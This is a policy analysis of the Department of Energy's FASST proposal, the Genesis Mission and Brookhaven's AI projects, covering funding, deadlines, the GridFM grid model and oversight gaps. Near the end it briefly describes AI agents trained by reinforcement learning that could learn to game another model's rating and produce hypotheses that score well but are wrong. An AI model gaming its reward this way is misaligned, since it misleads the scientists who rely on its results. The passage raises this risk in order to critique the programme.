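Staffing was another difficulty. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, cited an estimate by Stevens that FASST would need about 2,000 more people to develop and evaluate models and reorganise data. The 2023 report had already identified the loss of AI experts from the laboratories to industry as a problem. It proposed training existing scientists and recruiting more widely, which would take years. Paul DeCotis, a consultant whom Utility Dive interviewed, said that using AI also required a responsible governance structure, which FASST's third part at least named as a goal.

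The hardest objection to answer was that companies were far ahead and moving quickly, so a DOE model might be obsolete by the time it was built. The reply was that DOE could concentrate on scientific data and problems that companies neglected. This is reasonable for a model of particle collisions but much weaker for general reasoning, where a commercial model that improves every few months may overtake a specialised one.

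DOE had a stronger case for testing AI models. Judging whether a chatbot's answer about nuclear weapons is both correct and dangerous requires classified knowledge that NNSA's laboratories have and AI companies mostly lack. But a department that builds and tests its own models has a conflict of interest, so its testers would need some independence from its developers.

### Brookhaven's response to FASST

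The day after the roadmap came out, Kleese Van Dam (2024) emailed *DOE officially announces FASST* to her staff, the summer students and a dozen others at Brookhaven. She described FASST as a $2.4 billion, five-year programme, which makes it sound a fifth of its proposed size. She was enthusiastic about the accompanying video but didn't mention a role for Brookhaven. Torre Wenaus forwarded the email to his physics software group 38 minutes later.

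Hoisie's slides date from 23 January 2025, three days after Trump took office and revoked Biden's order on AI. They show the chart of FASST's four parts twice, first with a sum for each part and then with question marks instead. They also outline a "FASST 2.0 concept". The older slides had proposed 11 foundation models, including ones for clean energy, environmental science and carbon management. The new outline begins with nuclear threats and deterrence and doesn't mention climate or carbon. Its list of aims ends with basic science, which is most of what Brookhaven does.

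FASST 2.0 also gave companies a larger role. DOE's scientists would get "first class access" to the leading models, try them on DOE's own problems, and use the results to decide where to invest. This is largely a concession that companies were ahead, and it seems a sensible response.

One line in the slides is about prioritising investment in non-commercial AI capabilities "rather than on mitigating AI risks". It is a fragment in a list about global competition, so it may describe what other countries were doing. It is also unclear how much of this was Brookhaven's own thinking, because Hoisie credited several slides to Brian Spears of Livermore, and others resemble charts that Stevens and his colleagues had been showing for some time.

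### The AI Jam of February 2025

DOE tried out commercial models on 28 February 2025 at its 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied models, and Brookhaven was one of nine host sites, according to Plata and Yazak's *It's Time to Jam*. Paul Baity, from the laboratory's computing directorate, spent the day writing code to study quasiparticles, which are collective motions in a material that behave like particles. He had already used ChatGPT for small programming tasks and found it good at them, though it sometimes made mistakes.

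The organisers wanted to know how much "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, would raise research productivity. Hoisie's slides set out a plan to separate four influences on the quality of an answer: what the model had memorised, what extra documents it received, how well it reasoned, and how the scientist worded the question.

To do this, participants were to choose a problem they could approach in stages. For a fusion reactor, a scientist might first ask about the theory of fusion and then about existing designs. The scientist would next supply new data, ask which variables matter most, and examine the effect of one of them. The scientist would ask for a design only after working through several variables together. If the design is poor, the earlier answers help to show why. For example, the model may have lacked information about recent experiments,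 or it may have had the information and reasoned badly.

This is a good way to find a model's weaknesses, but it doesn't measure productivity well. The participants had to apply and already be proficient with AI, so they were probably more likely than their colleagues to find it useful. One day is also too short to test whether a promising answer holds up in the laboratory. None of the plan's research questions was about safety, although a thousand scientists with specialist knowledge would have been well placed to notice dangerous or subtly misleading answers.

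More such events were to follow. But according to the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood, FASST ended with the Biden administration and the Genesis Mission later replaced it.

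## The Genesis Mission and Brookhaven's projects in it

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, ten months after the FASST bill lapsed. Brookhaven now leads eight of its projects. DOE selected seven small ones in July 2026, and a $14.2 million project on AI for the electric grid followed in September. The order has detailed rules on security but none on checking AI models' answers or supervising AI agents.

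### The order and its deadlines

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It directs the energy secretary to build the American Science and Security Platform, which would give scientists shared access to supercomputers, federal datasets, foundation models for each field, and laboratory equipment that AI can control. It also calls for DOE to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, runs the mission.

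The Genesis Mission's best-known aim is to double the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade. This aim comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), not from the executive order. It requires growth of about 7% a year, but neither document defines a measure. By July 2026 the aim had become to double "R&D output", according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That is an easier target, because a country can raise its output just by spending more. The number of papers published wouldn't be a very good measure either, because AI can now write them.

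The order set seven deadlines. Several were for internal reviews, which DOE could finish without publishing anything, but outsiders can judge three of them.

DOE had until 23 January 2026 to send the White House a list of at least 20 technical challenges. It published 26 in February, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026), so it may well have met the deadline. A longer list, with problems from other agencies, was due 30 days after the first. It came out in July, apparently about five months late, with 33 challenges, some of them subsets of the original 26, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

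DOE had until 21 August to "seek to demonstrate" the platform on at least one challenge. In June it announced a test vehicle for flight experiments, which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had designed with AI and 3D printing. The agency's *NNSA Announces Aires Tide, a National Security Innovation* (2026) describes the vehicle as the platform's first tangible demonstration. DOE showed the platform at a summit in July. By its own account, DOE met the deadline, but a vehicle from the weapons programme is weak evidence that a university chemist can use the platform.

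Through the platform, users can access leading AI models, simulation agents and the laboratories' datasets, and connect their own tools, according to CDO Magazine. Logging in was one of the first problems its builders tackled, and Oak Ridge helped develop a single sign-on. Oak Ridge's computing director, Gina Tourassi, told FedScoop that this entry point was "the problem we wanted to tackle". Without it, a scientist who wants Brookhaven's data and Oak Ridge's computers would probably need separate accounts and approvals. However, a stolen login may now give access to more systems.

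The 33 challenges in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* range from childhood cancer to particle accelerators and nuclear weapons. Brookhaven links its work to seven of them, including accelerators, microelectronics, critical minerals and the electric grid. In one of the new challenges, NNSA and the Defense Department want AI agents to help shorten the design, testing and certification of weapon components. Certification is supposed to catch mistakes, so an AI error there could be especially serious.

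### Who pays, and what companies get

The sums in Genesis announcements are hard to compare, but the figures for DOE's own spending are the firmest. In December 2025, DOE announced $320 million, mostly for national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). DOE's call for proposals in March 2026 offered another $293.76 million (Department of Energy, 2026, *The Genesis Mission*).

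The White House's figure of more than $5 billion covers commitments from over 15 agencies, which are contributing datasets and facilities as well as research money. The Defense Department alone expected to commit over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, though that amount depends on Congress.

Industry partners have promised $2.5 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Much of this is computing time, access to models, and tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. Google's share includes $40 million in tokens and cloud credits, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Google sets the price of its own tokens, so supplying them may cost it far less than $40 million. The companies benefit because thousands of scientists get used to their products.

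The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) limits the public money that companies can together receive to about 20% of a project's requested budget. They must pay at least 20% of the cost of their own research, and half the cost of demonstrations. Foreign institutions can join a team but not lead one.

The call has two phases. A Phase I team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to build a research workflow that uses AI and measure whether it has an "AI advantage". DOE reviews the project after six months. Only a small fraction of teams will go on to Phase II, and the other projects will end. Phase II lasts three years and normally pays $6 million to $15 million, and some teams applied for it directly. The largest award is $60 million, for an Idaho National Laboratory project on nuclear reactors.

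### Security, reliability and oversight

The order's safety provisions are nearly all about security. DOE must follow rules on classified information, cybersecurity, supply chains and exports, and apply the "highest standards of vetting" to outside users. These rules address theft, intrusion and, to some extent, approved users with bad intentions.

The order does not provide the assurance that the 2020 report called for. It requires DOE to track where data came from but not to validate models or estimate their errors. DOE's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes an instrument that turns ideas into "trustworthy scientific output", and some of the work needed for this is under way. Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) list model validation among the subjects for working groups in the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies and universities take part. DOE also invited grid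 projects on uncertainty quantification.

The requirement to measure AI advantage also helps, because teams must compare AI with a baseline. But a workflow that is ten times faster on average can still fail badly in rare cases, and teams have little time to find those cases in a nine-month project.

The order does not mention alignment or human oversight of agents. It did require DOE to review which laboratories could run AI-directed experiments and the "technical and operational standards needed", which could include limits on what an agent may do without permission. Some projects do plan for oversight. Idaho's would use AI to design, license, build and operate reactors with "human-in-the-loop workflows", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*. Such workflows protect people only if the human has enough time and information to overrule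 the AI.

DOE must also report to the president every year on the platform's status, users, results and partnerships. The reports don't have to cover errors, accidents or security breaches.

### Brookhaven's seven small grants

Brookhaven National Laboratory takes part in two efforts that support the platform: the American Science Cloud and the Transformational AI Modeling Consortium. It does not claim a larger role in either. The American Science Cloud may take in successful models and workflows from the research projects.

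Its grants are more substantial. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) names the leaders of the seven projects, and Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab Awarded 7 Genesis Mission Projects* describes the work:

- Kevin Brown: virtual copies of particle accelerators that learn from live data and predict the machines' condition.
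- Alexei Klimentov: AI to manage data and computing for the Electron-Ion Collider and the Large Hadron Collider.
- Gabriella Carini: AI agents that tune quantum sensors for physics experiments.
- Soumayajit Mandal: faster design of custom chips for scientific instruments.
- Arthur Sedlacek: a chamber in which AI creates and maintains clouds on demand, to improve models of weather and climate.
- David Park: a way to join the mission's many AI models into one reasoning system.
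- Yihui Ren: MARS, a network of AI agents that generates research hypotheses.

Most of these projects build on Brookhaven's existing work, especially in physics and instruments. Ren had registered for both the 2019 and 2022 planning meetings, but a grant seven years after the first meeting doesn't show that attending helped.

The seven grants are worth $3.5 million to $5.25 million in total. Hendrik Hamann, Brookhaven's chief AI scientist for innovation, science and security, told Ocasio that they could approach $5 million. That is about 0.6% of the laboratory's annual budget. Partners will receive some of the money. Sedlacek's project, for example, includes three universities and a quantum computing company. DOE can still withdraw a selection during negotiations, according to *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the department's summary of its environmental and biological awards.

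Brookhaven leads slightly more projects than the average DOE laboratory. DOE's laboratories lead 87 of the 278 projects, or about five each, while universities lead 168, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Sandia leads six (Sandia National Laboratories, 2026), and Pacific Northwest leads 16 (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, *Genesis Mission Awards to Accelerate AI Integration Across PNNL Science Mission*, 2026).

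Brookhaven was contributing to 29 projects led by other institutions in July and to 30 by October. Livermore and MIT lead two that extend a foundation model for nuclear and particle physics. The University of Arkansas leads one on making AI models in power grids robust to attack.

### A billion simulations of the electric grid

The grid project is Brookhaven's largest role in Genesis. It aims to build GridFM, a foundation model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours. Hamann leads the project, and the partners include MIT, Cornell, Stony Brook, IBM Research, NVIDIA and several electric utilities. Brookhaven's share is $3.9 million over three years, or 27% of the total.

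Planners use simulations to find out what would happen if, say, a data centre opened in a certain town. They need to know how much power would flow through each line and whether any line would overload. To calculate this, software looks for voltages that satisfy an equation at every node of the grid (roughly, every substation):

P<sub>i</sub> = V<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> V<sub>j</sub>(G<sub>ij</sub> cos θ<sub>ij</sub> + B<sub>ij</sub> sin θ<sub>ij</sub>)

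P<sub>i</sub> is the power entering the grid at node i. V<sub>i</sub> and V<sub>j</sub> are the voltages at nodes i and j, and θ<sub>ij</sub> is the difference in timing between their alternating cycles. G<sub>ij</sub> and B<sub>ij</sub> describe the electrical connections. A similar equation covers reactive power, which helps to hold voltages steady. The equations multiply unknown voltages together and include sines and cosines of unknown angles, so no simple formula solves them for a real grid. The software has to start with a guess, measure how far the equations are from balancing, and improve the guess, usually several times.

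One such calculation is quick, but planners need a lot of them. Suppose a utility is considering 12 sites for a data centre. It wants to know whether the grid would cope with the loss of any one of its 10,000 lines in every hour of a year. That makes 12 × 8,760 × 10,000 cases, or about a billion. At one second each, a single processor would need about 33 years. Standard models can take months or more for such projections, according to *Brookhaven Lab leads artificial intelligence project for energy grid innovation* (Harrington, 2026).

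A grid foundation model learns from cases that conventional software has already solved. Developers can hide some of the voltages and train the model to fill them in, as they do with words for a language model. The trained model produces an answer without repeated guessing, and developers can adapt it to a particular utility's network.

Brookhaven National Laboratory says its AI approach is "more than 100 times faster" than traditional methods, but this figure means little without the size of the grid, the hardware and the accuracy. In the example above, a hundredfold gain would cut 32 years to about 116 days on one processor, so finishing in a day would still take more than 100 processors. Conventional software could also finish in a day by running the cases on 11,600 processors at once. A DOE supercomputer could do that, but that much computing would be expensive for a utility. GridFM's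 main benefit may therefore be to make this kind of study affordable for ordinary planners.

The laboratory also claims that its approach eliminates the need for large infrastructure investments. This seems too strong, because a simulation can only find spare capacity on existing lines.

### Checking the grid model's answers

The most dangerous error would be to call a case safe when a line would overload. A false alarm might lead a utility to waste money on a line it didn't need, but it is less likely to cause a blackout.

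Average accuracy is a poor measure of how many overloads a model misses. Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous and the model misses 1% of the dangerous ones. If it raised no false alarms, it would be right 99.999% of the time but still miss 10,000 overloads in a billion cases. If planners used conventional software to recheck 10,000 randomly chosen cases that the model had labeled safe, they would probably find no misses, because a sample of that size would contain only 0.1 misses on average.

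They would do better to rerun cases in which the model predicts that a line will be close to its limit, and cases unlike its training data, such as a record heat wave with a large power station out of service. They could also check every case by putting the model's voltages back into the equation above, since that takes no guessing. A large imbalance would show that the answer was wrong.

None of these checks would catch bad data. If a utility's records overstate how much power a line can carry, a plan that overloads the line will pass both GridFM and the conventional software.

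The developers plan to make GridFM open source, which will let outside engineers test it but could also help attackers find the rare combinations of failures that would black out a city. Catherine Jereza, the DOE official who announced the award, told Harrington that the platform could be crucial in responding to cyberattacks.

### The science exocortex

In Brookhaven's planned science exocortex, each AI agent would specialise in a task such as searching the literature or generating hypotheses. Ren's MARS project works towards this. It uses reinforcement learning, and deciding what to reward is difficult. Testing a hypothesis in the laboratory may take months, so developers will be tempted to use a quicker score, such as another AI model's rating. The agents could then learn to write hypotheses that the model rates highly but that turn out to be wrong.

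If the literature agent misreads a paper, the other agents may build on the mistake, and a scientist who sees only the final hypothesis will struggle to trace it. A complete record of each agent's work would help, as would requiring a person's approval before an agent operates an instrument. Brookhaven's AI strategy describes AI and "human ingenuity" working together, which implies that people will stay involved but isn't itself a safeguard.

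### Does Genesis take money from other research?

DOE funded its Genesis call from its budgets for current and earlier years, which worried people who depend on the same budgets. According to AIP, the heads of the Office of Science's divisions had already said that running facilities took up more of their money each year and left less for research. Gil announced the $320 million for AI at about the same time. If the total stays fixed, money for AI has to come from other work.

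In Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, argued that Genesis should be one part of federal research and not a substitute for other agencies' work.

Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He told Wilkinson in the same month that the mission was "limited by funding" and needed more investment from Congress. New money would largely answer the critics, but Congress has so far been unwilling to provide as much as he wants. Both chambers rejected the administration's request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. A Senate committee's draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. DOE is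 operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary measure that expires on 11 December.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as diversion. The Office of Science supports all seven of Brookhaven's small projects, and a physicist who wins a grant for AI at a collider is still doing physics, but those who have no use for AI in their work can't apply. Comparing what each DOE programme spent on research without AI before and after November 2025 would do much to settle the question.

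Brookhaven could lose more from cuts to its other funding than it is likely to gain from its seven Genesis grants. For example, a 3% cut to what the nuclear physics programme paid it in fiscal 2019 would have been larger than the grants' likely total.
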